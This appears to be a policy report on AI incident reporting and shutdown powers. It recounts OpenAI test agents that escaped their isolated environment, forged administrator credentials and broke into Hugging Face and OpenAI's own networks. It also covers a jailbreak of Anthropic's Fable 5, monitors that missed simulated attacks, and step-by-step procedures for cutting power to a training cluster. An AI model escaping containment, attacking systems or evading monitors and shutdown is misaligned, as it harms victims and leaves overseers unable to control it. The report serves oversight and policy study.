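In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Agents that should have stayed in an isolated test environment reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. The date of the June 27 alert comes from Casar's letter. The other dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report, and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

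| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | OpenAI's security systems flag suspicious activity; evaluations continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident and makes repairs; evaluations later resume |
| July 11 | Agents first run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
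| July 13 | The agents' last dated actions against Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity on its own network |
| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence and connect the cases |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly acknowledges that its models were responsible |

The day of detection is less certain. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on July 13, that would put detection on Saturday, July 11.

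Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials without needing to know the source of the attack. To reconstruct the attack, it used AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which it says took hours instead of the usual days. Safety filters on commercial models blocked the work at first because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open model on its own computers. An office that plans to verify incidents with AI would be wise to test its tools on real attack logs beforehand.

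But Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems. They kept running at OpenAI and attacked OpenAI's internal networks from July 13 to 19. Somebody had to discover whose agents they were before they could be stopped at the source, and that took until July 20.

OpenAI and Hugging Face had each collected evidence before they compared notes, so the match between their findings was much stronger than a claim by either company. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

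OpenAI says it made the connection on July 20 and contacted Hugging Face the same day. On that account, ignorance caused most of the ten-day delay, although the headline in Tom's Hardware suggests that OpenAI kept quiet. The earlier warnings are harder to excuse. OpenAI concedes that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know how significant the agents' communication was, although another team had seen signs of it in May. It also concedes that some early signals should have prompted a faster response.

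Even after the attribution, OpenAI needed time to stop its own model. Staff reported that all work with that family of models was shut down by July 23. But the company says it stopped all training and inference with the model on July 25, and on July 29 it shut down another version it had found since then. An outside authority that accepted the first report would have closed the case six days before this last shutdown.

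Outsiders still had little to check. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior, but Casar objects that they had only six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. That period excluded the first signs in May and the later attacks on OpenAI itself. A House bill from July would require independent security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to a news report on Rep. Lieu's website. These auditors could corroborate a future incident report faster if they already had access when it arrived.

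It also remained unclear which authorities knew about the intrusion. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement. The National (2026) asked the FBI on July 23 whether OpenAI had too, and the bureau declined to comment. In September, Casar complained that OpenAI's reply to Congress still didn't name any agency it had informed.

### The Medicare case

News of a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, took much longer to reach the government. The access occurred on June 18. OpenAI learned of it sometime in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after learning of it. The earlier delay was a failure of detection. A faster reporting rule could have shortened only the time after OpenAI knew, because a reporting deadline can't start until somebody notices the incident.

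### OpenAI's thirty minutes

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by setting deadlines for raising and acting on alerts. Fortune (2026) reported on August 18 that new monitoring tools are supposed to alert safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the teams can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they have to pause the training run. OpenAI's post of August 26 says that responders are "expected" to do this for the most severe alerts. Together, the two periods allow up to an hour, more than a third of the time that 100,000 H100s would need to exceed the MIRI draft's training limit.

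The rule makes pausing the default when the evidence is unclear. In early July, by contrast, evaluations resumed while OpenAI still didn't understand what its agents had been doing.

OpenAI also described its plans to Congress in a reply to Casar and his fellow Democrat Doris Matsui. Casar dates the reply August 31, and his office published it with his response on September 2 in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Reuters reviewed the letter and reported that engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. The August post had already named fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as the eventual goal. For now, people still receive the alert and make the decision (The Next Web, 2026).

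OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time for the 30-minute check. The claim deserves some caution, because OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from this incident, and the next one may look different. The monitors also read the model's written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect its actual goals. A strict rule about alerts can't help with an attack that triggers none. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that monitors at Anthropic, a rival developer, missed half of 40 specially designed simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

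The 30-minute rule is also an internal one that OpenAI can change, and following it doesn't by itself alert a government. *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that in September the company was urging Congress to adopt national safety requirements that include incident reporting. In a letter of September 9, Senator Josh Hawley accused OpenAI of recklessly continuing its tests after detecting rogue behavior.

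### What the law requires, and when

Legal deadlines for reporting run from "without undue delay" to 15 days.

| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
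| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers, to a state office | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |

Article 55 covers the kind of model that an international halt would target. A voluntary EU code of practice adds specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Article 73 covers systems used in areas such as hiring or medical devices, and the EU has postponed the main duties for those systems until at least December 2027. But Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report first and fill in the details later, a rule that would be useful in any reporting system.

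The starting point of a reporting period can matter more than its length. If a 72-hour period had begun with OpenAI's security incident on July 5, it would have ended on July 8, three days before the agents ran commands at Hugging Face. A 15-day period would have ended on July 20, a week after the attack was over. But California's period starts when a developer discovers a reportable incident, and New York's starts when the developer determines that one has occurred. On July 5, OpenAI didn't yet understand what it had found. A company that investigates slowly can therefore get more time before it must report, even if it reports promptly once it has an answer.

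The definitions in SB 53 also leave gaps. Loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and began in a test of hacking skills, so a lawyer could argue that OpenAI had no duty to report it in California.

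An SB 53 report has to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It doesn't have to name a data center or request any action. That may be enough for a state that wants to learn from incidents, but an official who had to stop a cluster immediately would need to ask the company for the rest. According to *The Law of Stop*, American state laws on AI create duties to report, assess or disclose, but don't give anyone the power to halt a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act, a pending House bill, would give federal officials that power. None of the four provisions in the table would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government about Medicare.

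### Reports between governments

The closest precedent for a duty to warn other states comes from nuclear power. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet Union announced the accident only on April 28, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. That September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to notify others "forthwith" if an accident may send significant radiation across their borders. The state must report the accident's nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location, and then provide the data others need to protect themselves. Each state also designates a point of contact.

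The convention doesn't oblige anyone to shut down a reactor, and it sets no deadline in hours. It works partly because neighboring countries can measure radiation themselves and detect an accident that a state hasn't reported. An AI incident may leave no trace abroad until agents attack something there. Even then, the victim may not know where the agents came from, as Hugging Face found. A similar convention for AI would therefore need stronger rules on preserving logs and giving outsiders access to them.

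The United States and China have so far announced a looser arrangement. On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Washington said both sides had agreed to that name. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The two governments were due to hold their next exchange by November.

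As announced, the channel gives each government a place to send a warning, but does not require the recipient to investigate it or stop a cluster. If officials in Beijing received a genuine American report about a Chinese data center, they would still have to decide whether Chinese law allowed anyone to order the data center to stop. Officials in Washington would face the same question under American law about a data center in the United States.

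## What a legal order to stop can and cannot do

On June 12, 2026, the US government got Anthropic to withdraw two of its most capable AI models worldwide in a single evening. It used export-control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign buyers, because no American AI law lets an official halt a running system. The order cut off the models' users but didn't switch off any chips. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the House, would create an emergency power, but its drafters also seem to have been thinking more about public services than training runs.

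### The June directive

On June 9, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The public got Fable 5, whose classifiers (smaller AI systems that check each conversation) block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for cyber defense. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

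Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, took its findings to administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11. Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unexplained "national security threat". The models were still online at 2:30 p.m. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

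The law firm HSF Kramer attributes the 90-minute deadline to the written directive, but Axios attributes it to the phone call, and only one unnamed source supports it. According to Digital Today, Politico reported a request to withdraw the models voluntarily within 24 hours. The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic needed a little over four and a half hours to comply. That is fast for a service with so many users, but a very large cluster could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in that time.

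The letter required a license before any foreign national could use the models, in the United States or abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter still allowed Anthropic to serve Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Similarly, if an order named one customer's training run and a data center operator couldn't tell which machines were working on it, the operator would have to stop the whole hall. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship. This might allow a narrower cutoff next time.

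### What the letter reached

Anthropic kept its other models online, so it could use the same chips for other work. It also kept the weights. An export license governs who may receive a technology, and American employees could have continued training a successor model without a license.

Within those limits, the order also cut off Fable 5 on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where Anthropic sold access to the model and later had to restore it. One letter to Anthropic was enough because the company controlled every authorized copy. If Anthropic had published the weights, anyone who had downloaded them could have kept running the model.

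Anthropic refused the government's requests on Friday morning but obeyed the formal order that evening. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, and Anthropic then negotiated instead of suing. Governments can expect similar behavior from other companies with offices, employees and customers in their territory. They have much less power over someone who is hiding a cluster or working for a rival state, and they can't prosecute AI agents that have taken over a data center.

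### Doubtful evidence and doubtful law

The government's case against Fable 5 is hard to assess because the government disclosed no specific finding. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to another part of the department and confirmed that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order, S&P Global (2026) reported.

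Anthropic objected on the day of the order, complaining in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It later tested the reported technique and found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including some much older ones, could write the exploit code. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the researchers had found. Anthropic had a stake in these results, but they are better evidence than an undisclosed evaluation because anyone with the report could repeat the tests.

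Export officials often use "is informed" letters, which privately tell a company that it needs a license for a particular transaction. These letters have usually covered sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, one of the rules cited in the Anthropic letter concerns military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China.

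It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Handing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can legally count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the exporter "releases" the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. In 2016 the export-control bureau explained that potential access alone doesn't release a technology. Commerce could reply that a user can copy many of a model's abilities by asking it enough questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard essay argues that this is a stretch, partly because the rules exempt compiled software even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face, but notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls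 to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

Legion Legaltech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23, but the suit couldn't delay the withdrawal because Anthropic had already complied. Legal doubts would matter more in a halt that lasted years and cost operators billions, because the operators would have the time and motive to go to court.

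### The staged return

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, and included their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

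Two and a half weeks is a long time to keep a service offline on disputed evidence. Stopping first and checking afterwards makes more sense when a stop expires unless officials can justify it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a review agency that could check an urgent claim within 72 hours and then order a temporary remedy. The agency would have to publish a written determination within 30 days, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. The remedy would depend on the danger, so a narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring. Rasser argues that a 72-hour check is feasible because the agency would already have tested the model before release. That is plausible for a jailbreak in a public model, but less so for a secret training run that inspectors have never seen.

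### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on July 23 as H.R. 9917. The table follows the draft Lieu posted, which may differ in detail from the introduced version. The draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion. That undercuts the complaint in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to that one incident.

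| Provision | What the draft would do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Covers companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million | Developers that haven't released a product; companies that only rent out chips |
| Capabilities | Requires the means to stop inference, end user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down | Whether "shut down" includes training |
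| Reports | Gives companies 15 days after they become aware of an incident | Faster warning of an emergency |
| Order | Lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order proportionate action after determining that an incident has occurred | Dangers that haven't yet caused an incident |
| Compliance | Requires the company to preserve weights and records, notify users and confirm that it has carried out the order, "as soon as practicable" | A deadline in hours |
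| Verification | Has officials check by audit, telemetry, inspection or other forensic review | A deadline for the check |
| Appeal | Allows a petition to the Secretary within 48 hours and to a federal appeals court within 60 days | When an order expires |
| Fines | Sets a maximum of $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions | Payment without a prior hearing |

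The bill covers far fewer models than the MIRI draft. If renting an H100 costs $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours. At the optimistic speed assumed for the treaty limits, that is about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 140 times the amount at which the MIRI draft bans training. The revenue test narrows coverage further, because a new company could spend billions on a model and remain outside the law until the year after its sales first reach $500 million. The Secretary could close some of these gaps by rule, and would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

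The company would have to shut down its own system. Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or returning customers to an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The binding rule on shutdown capabilities is due 90 days after enactment, but the department has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, so the rule could come before the standards.

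An emergency order requires a "covered incident", and the draft recognizes four kinds. In the first, a system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down. In the second, it hides its abilities or actions from a monitor. In the third, its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The fourth is loss of control, which broadly means that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. This clause could allow an order before anyone is hurt. But training a model above an agreed compute limit isn't a covered incident, even if an international halt forbids it.

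The draft sets no deadline for the shutdown itself. Its phrase "as soon as practicable" applies only to preserving the records, notifying users and confirming compliance. The Secretary could presumably write a deadline into each order. Anthropic took less than five hours to remove a public service, which gives officials some basis for choosing a deadline, but they would need separate figures for a training cluster.

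The bill's appeal clause favors stopping quickly. A company can ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it has to keep the system off while it waits, and the appeal fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. Rasser's proposal puts the burden on the government instead, since an order would lapse if the government missed its deadline. The bill's approach is safer in the first week of an emergency. But because it sets no expiry date or conditions for restarting, a company might have no clear way to turn the system back on even after fixing the fault.

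The fines would be ruinous for the smallest covered companies. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a daily fine of $20 million would cost it two weeks' revenue for each day it defied the order. A company with $36.5 billion in annual revenue takes in $100 million a day and could afford to defy an order for a while if the model were valuable enough. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to seek an injunction, which would probably worry a large company more than the fine, because executives who ignore a court order can go to jail for contempt.

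### Tests and training runs

The bill excludes incidents that happen in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Developers deliberately provoke bad behavior in such tests, and without an exception they might have to report every successful test to Homeland Security as an incident. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an internal OpenAI test, so Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would have applied to that break-in, which made the bill famous.

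Homeland Security could reasonably argue that the draft's testing exception doesn't cover what the agents did on Hugging Face's servers. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and those servers were outside the environment that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the agents were still pursuing the test's objective, and could also rely on the phrase "other structured testing", which the draft doesn't define. The Secretary couldn't settle the matter by updating definitions, because that power covers the definitions of companies and systems but not of incidents. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the exception to effects that stay inside the test environment.

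Broadband Breakfast also points out that OpenAI hadn't released the model, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties. That may be less of an obstacle, because the draft applies the third-party test to the company and defines a covered system only by the cost of its computing. A company that qualifies because of one model could arguably have to obey an order about another it hasn't released.

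It is harder to interpret the bill as covering training. The list of required capabilities mentions inference and user access, but the first stage of training, in which a model learns from stored text, needs neither. A regulator trying to stop a training run could rely on the catch-all requirement to "shut down such technology". The bill also mentions "compute allocation", but only among measures that the Secretary must consider. Both phrases refer to a system "developed" with more than $100 million of computing, and a new model halfway through its first training run may not qualify yet.

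Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is different because the model produces answers and learns from their scores. Producing those answers is inference, so an order to stop all inference would interrupt reinforcement learning too. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed training more directly by explicitly including the training of a covered model in its definition of a "full shutdown".

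As of November 26, 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the congressional term ended on January 3, 2027. If it isn't, he will have to reintroduce it.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to do the required minimum instead of competing on safety. The June directive is some evidence against his first point, since officials got a service withdrawn within hours. But they knew whom to call, which no official could have known during the Hugging Face attack.

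### When nobody stops the system

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez tried to measure how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. Following a protocol he had fixed in advance, two language models from different laboratories independently coded about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Of the 1,213 cases Perez retained, roughly 80 percent involved no stop.

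The models also judged whether a stop had been possible and, if so, what was missing. Where an AI system spread false information or caused economic or social harm, as with deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, legal authority was usually missing. Somebody could have intervened in practice, but without a clear right to do so. For physical harm and for systems acting on their own, such as vehicles and robots, the technical means were mostly missing.

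More autonomous systems were more likely to be stopped, despite the missing technical means. Both results can be true, because a crashed car is obvious to everyone nearby and its owner can stop driving it, while a biased score may affect people for years before anyone notices.

The 80 percent figure needs some caution because the database probably contains too few successful stops. People are less likely to report a failure that an engineer stopped before it hurt anyone. Two language models can also make the same mistake if they learned from similar text, and a short news report may lack the detail to show whether a stop was possible. The cases also differ greatly from a halt on computing. For example, removing a deepfake from a website tells us little about stopping 10,000 chips in a guarded building.

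Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume. The AI Kill Switch Act would improve on this by requiring companies to preserve weights and records, but it has no rule for restarting. Perez proposes a public emergency power to interrupt AI through the infrastructure it runs on, and duties to maintain the capacity to stop it at several points. An order under such a power could go to a data center even if the developer refused to cooperate, which neither the June letter nor the House bill provides for.

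### European and British powers

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". It also requires users to suspend such a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Perez objects that these provisions leave unclear who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and when the system may return. Other articles of the Act partly answer the first question by letting national authorities require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system.

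The European Commission has that role for general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company earning $36.5 billion a year, 3 percent would be about $1.1 billion, equal to 55 days of the maximum American fine.

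But the Commission's powers mainly cover what companies sell in Europe. A developer could withdraw a model from the European market and keep running it in Texas. The Act also generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it is poorly suited to stopping an unreleased model in training.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would regulate large data centers as essential services and let ministers direct regulated companies to act against cyber threats to national security. A minister could plausibly use this power against a data center whose machines were attacking other networks, but it would be much harder to present a training run as a cyber threat merely because it exceeded a treaty limit.

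### Orders that cross a border

A treaty binds the states that join it, but it doesn't automatically oblige a company or a technician to do anything. In 2004, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexican nationals because the authorities hadn't properly informed them of their right to contact their consulate. One of them, José Medellín, asked American courts to apply the ruling. In 2008, the US Supreme Court decided that the ruling bound the country internationally but that domestic courts couldn't enforce it because Congress had passed no law to carry it out, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

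An order from the Technical Body in the MIRI draft could fail in the same way. Suppose it told a data center in Virginia to pause a training run at 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Unless an American law gave the order effect, the operator could refuse without breaking any domestic rule. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't help, because the run wouldn't be a covered incident. Export controls could keep foreigners from getting the finished model but wouldn't stop Americans from training it. Congress would have to name an official who must carry out treaty orders, set a deadline for operators to comply, and authorize someone to enter their sites if they refuse. It would also need to protect operators from lawsuits by customers whose work they interrupt.

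A government can sometimes reach a foreign site through the company that runs it. In the invented case of the Norwegian power company, suppose the data center near Montreal belongs to an American company. Norway would send its request to Canada, but the US government could also order the company's headquarters to stop the machines. The Kill Switch Act allows investigations abroad only where other applicable law permits them, so American inspectors would probably need Canada's consent to enter the data center and check that the machines had stopped. If the company were Chinese and the data center were in China, Norway and the United States could only ask the Chinese government to stop the machines.

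The June directive showed that an order to a company can take effect abroad, since a letter from Washington cut off users in every allied country. It also gave those countries a reason to put their technology beyond the reach of American orders. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, responded that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight" (Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). If France moved its important services to French companies and data centers, an American order would no longer stop them, and a halt would depend more on French law.

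States can make one another's requests binding if they legislate for it in advance. Members of the European Union arrest and surrender suspects on each other's warrants because each has written that duty into its own law. Canada and Norway, for example, could agree that each must pause a cluster for two hours when it receives a correctly signed request from the other. A longer stop would require evidence that the host state has verified. Each state would also need to limit how often the other could make these requests.

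The host state can instead agree beforehand to a technical control, such as a chip license that a foreign party can withhold without help from the host's courts or police. Without such a control, a foreign request can stop a cluster only if the host's officials turn it into an order and people at the site, or the company that runs it, carry it out.

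## Stopping a cluster on site

Suppose Canada orders the data center near Montreal to stop Hall 4, which holds 10,000 H100s, and the staff are willing to obey. They could cut the power within seconds. An orderly shutdown might take an hour or two, but it loses less work, preserves the logs and keeps the cooling on until the chips are off.

### The shutdown sequence

Times marked "est." are rough estimates for a hall of this size with trained staff on duty.

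| Step | Who can do it | Time | What it costs | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | Cluster administrator | A few minutes (est.) | Work since the last checkpoint | Resubmit the jobs, in minutes |
| Block new jobs | Cluster administrator | Under a minute (est.) | Permitted work has to wait | One command |
| Isolate the network | Network engineer | Minutes by command, hours by hand (est.) | Users lose the service; staff may lose remote control | One command, or hours of recabling |
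| Shut down servers | System administrator | 2–10 minutes (est.) | Anything held only in memory | A power-on command and up to half an hour of startup (est.) |
| Open rack or hall circuits | Electrician or facility staff | Seconds with an emergency button, up to an hour breaker by breaker (est.) | Everything else on the circuit; a few parts may fail at restart | Close the breakers after hours of checks (est.) |
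| Secure batteries and generators | Facility staff | 15–60 minutes (est.) | The site loses its protection against outages | Reconnect and test them, in hours (est.) |

An administrator cancels jobs through the scheduler, the program that assigns work to chips. Slurm, a widely used scheduler, signals a canceled job to exit and by default kills it 30 seconds later. If the training program saves a checkpoint every hour, the stop destroys half an hour of work on average, or about $4,500 of machine time at Hall 4's $9,000 an hour. Developers are used to such losses. Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 H100s, or one every 2.8 hours, and software handled nearly all the recoveries. Such software may also restart a canceled job, so in a halt the administrator has to block new jobs at almost the same moment.

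Isolating the network can mean cutting the site's outside connection or the links between its servers. Cutting the outside connection prevents anyone from copying the weights out or restarting jobs from elsewhere, but a training run inside the hall continues. Cutting the links between servers breaks up a large run, because the chips have to exchange updates constantly, though each eight-chip server can still work alone. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests unplugging these cables as a quick way to slow training, but concludes that current prototypes of a related method, which limits servers to inference by restricting communication between them, would probably be ineffective.

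Shutting down a server doesn't cut its electricity. A small management computer inside it stays on, so an administrator can start the server again from another city. To prevent that, somebody at the site has to open the breakers that feed the racks.

*The Law of Stop* cites IEC 60204-1, a safety standard for factory machines that makes a similar distinction between stops that remove the power and stops that leave it on. Under that standard, only a stop that removes the power qualifies as an emergency stop, so canceling the jobs in Hall 4 wouldn't qualify.

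The orderly sequence assumes that administrators still control the machines. The OpenAI agents that forged administrator credentials in July might have been able to unblock a job queue or reopen a network port. If agents may be in control, staff should disconnect the outside cables and open the breakers first, even though work will be lost.

### Batteries, generators and the grid

Electricity from the grid passes through a transformer to a transfer switch, which can select the grid or the site's generators. It then goes through an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries cover short gaps, and through breakers to the racks. If staff open a rack breaker, neither the batteries nor the generators can supply the chips in that rack. If somebody cuts the grid connection instead, the batteries take over at once and can typically last 5 to 15 minutes (est.), and the generators usually start within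 the first minute.

In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centers to switch to backup power. The grid lost roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once, but the data centers could keep running on their own supplies.

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours of generator fuel on site, and many operators store enough for one to three days (est.). Hall 4 draws about 14 megawatts. At roughly 0.27 liters of diesel per kilowatt-hour, its generators would burn 3,800 liters an hour, or a road tanker's load every nine hours. With two days' fuel, the hall could start a training run after losing grid power and pass 10^24 FLOP, which takes 28 hours, before the fuel ran out. So whoever cuts the grid connection also has to switch the generators out of automatic mode, lock them off and disconnect the batteries.

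On-site generation is spreading, partly because grid operators encourage it. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ireland's grid operator has required data centers of 10 megavolt-amperes or more (about 10 megawatts) to provide generation on or near the site since December 2025. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, plans a faster connection process for data centers that bring their own power plants. These policies help the grid but make it harder to stop a data center from outside.

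### What a grid operator can disconnect

Grid operators can open breakers at a substation from a control room. In June 2025, Texas extended this power to data centers with Senate Bill 6. The law requires data centers and other large, non-critical users to accept curtailment when the state's grid operator, ERCOT, has to cut off customers to protect the grid, Utility Dive reported. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* describes this as a power to disconnect them remotely. Data centers that connect beside an existing power plant need a "kill switch" under ERCOT's control, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

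The law defines a large load as 75 megawatts or more, enough for about 54,000 H100s. Its details depend on rules from the state's Public Utility Commission. Boldt noted that the commission voted on March 12, 2026, to publish a draft of the connection standards. Perkins Coie, another law firm, expected it to adopt the final rules during 2026. In one case involving a data center next to a power plant, the commission required ERCOT to give at least 60 minutes' notice "when practicable", White & Case reports. An hour's notice is reasonable in a power shortage, but an operator violating a halt could use it to prepare the generators.

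Senate Bill 6 is a useful precedent because it requires remote disconnection equipment and procedures for using it. But the law applies to grid emergencies and gives ERCOT no role in enforcing limits on AI. It is also meant to reduce demand on the grid, which a data center can do without computing less. A separate voluntary program, for example, lets large users either ramp down or switch to backup generation, which can keep all their chips running.

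Of the nine grid operators that Song and colleagues compared, six already use agreements that let them curtail large customers' power, and three are planning or discussing them. These agreements could give a government a contact and a working switch for each site, but the government would still need authority to use them for a halt.

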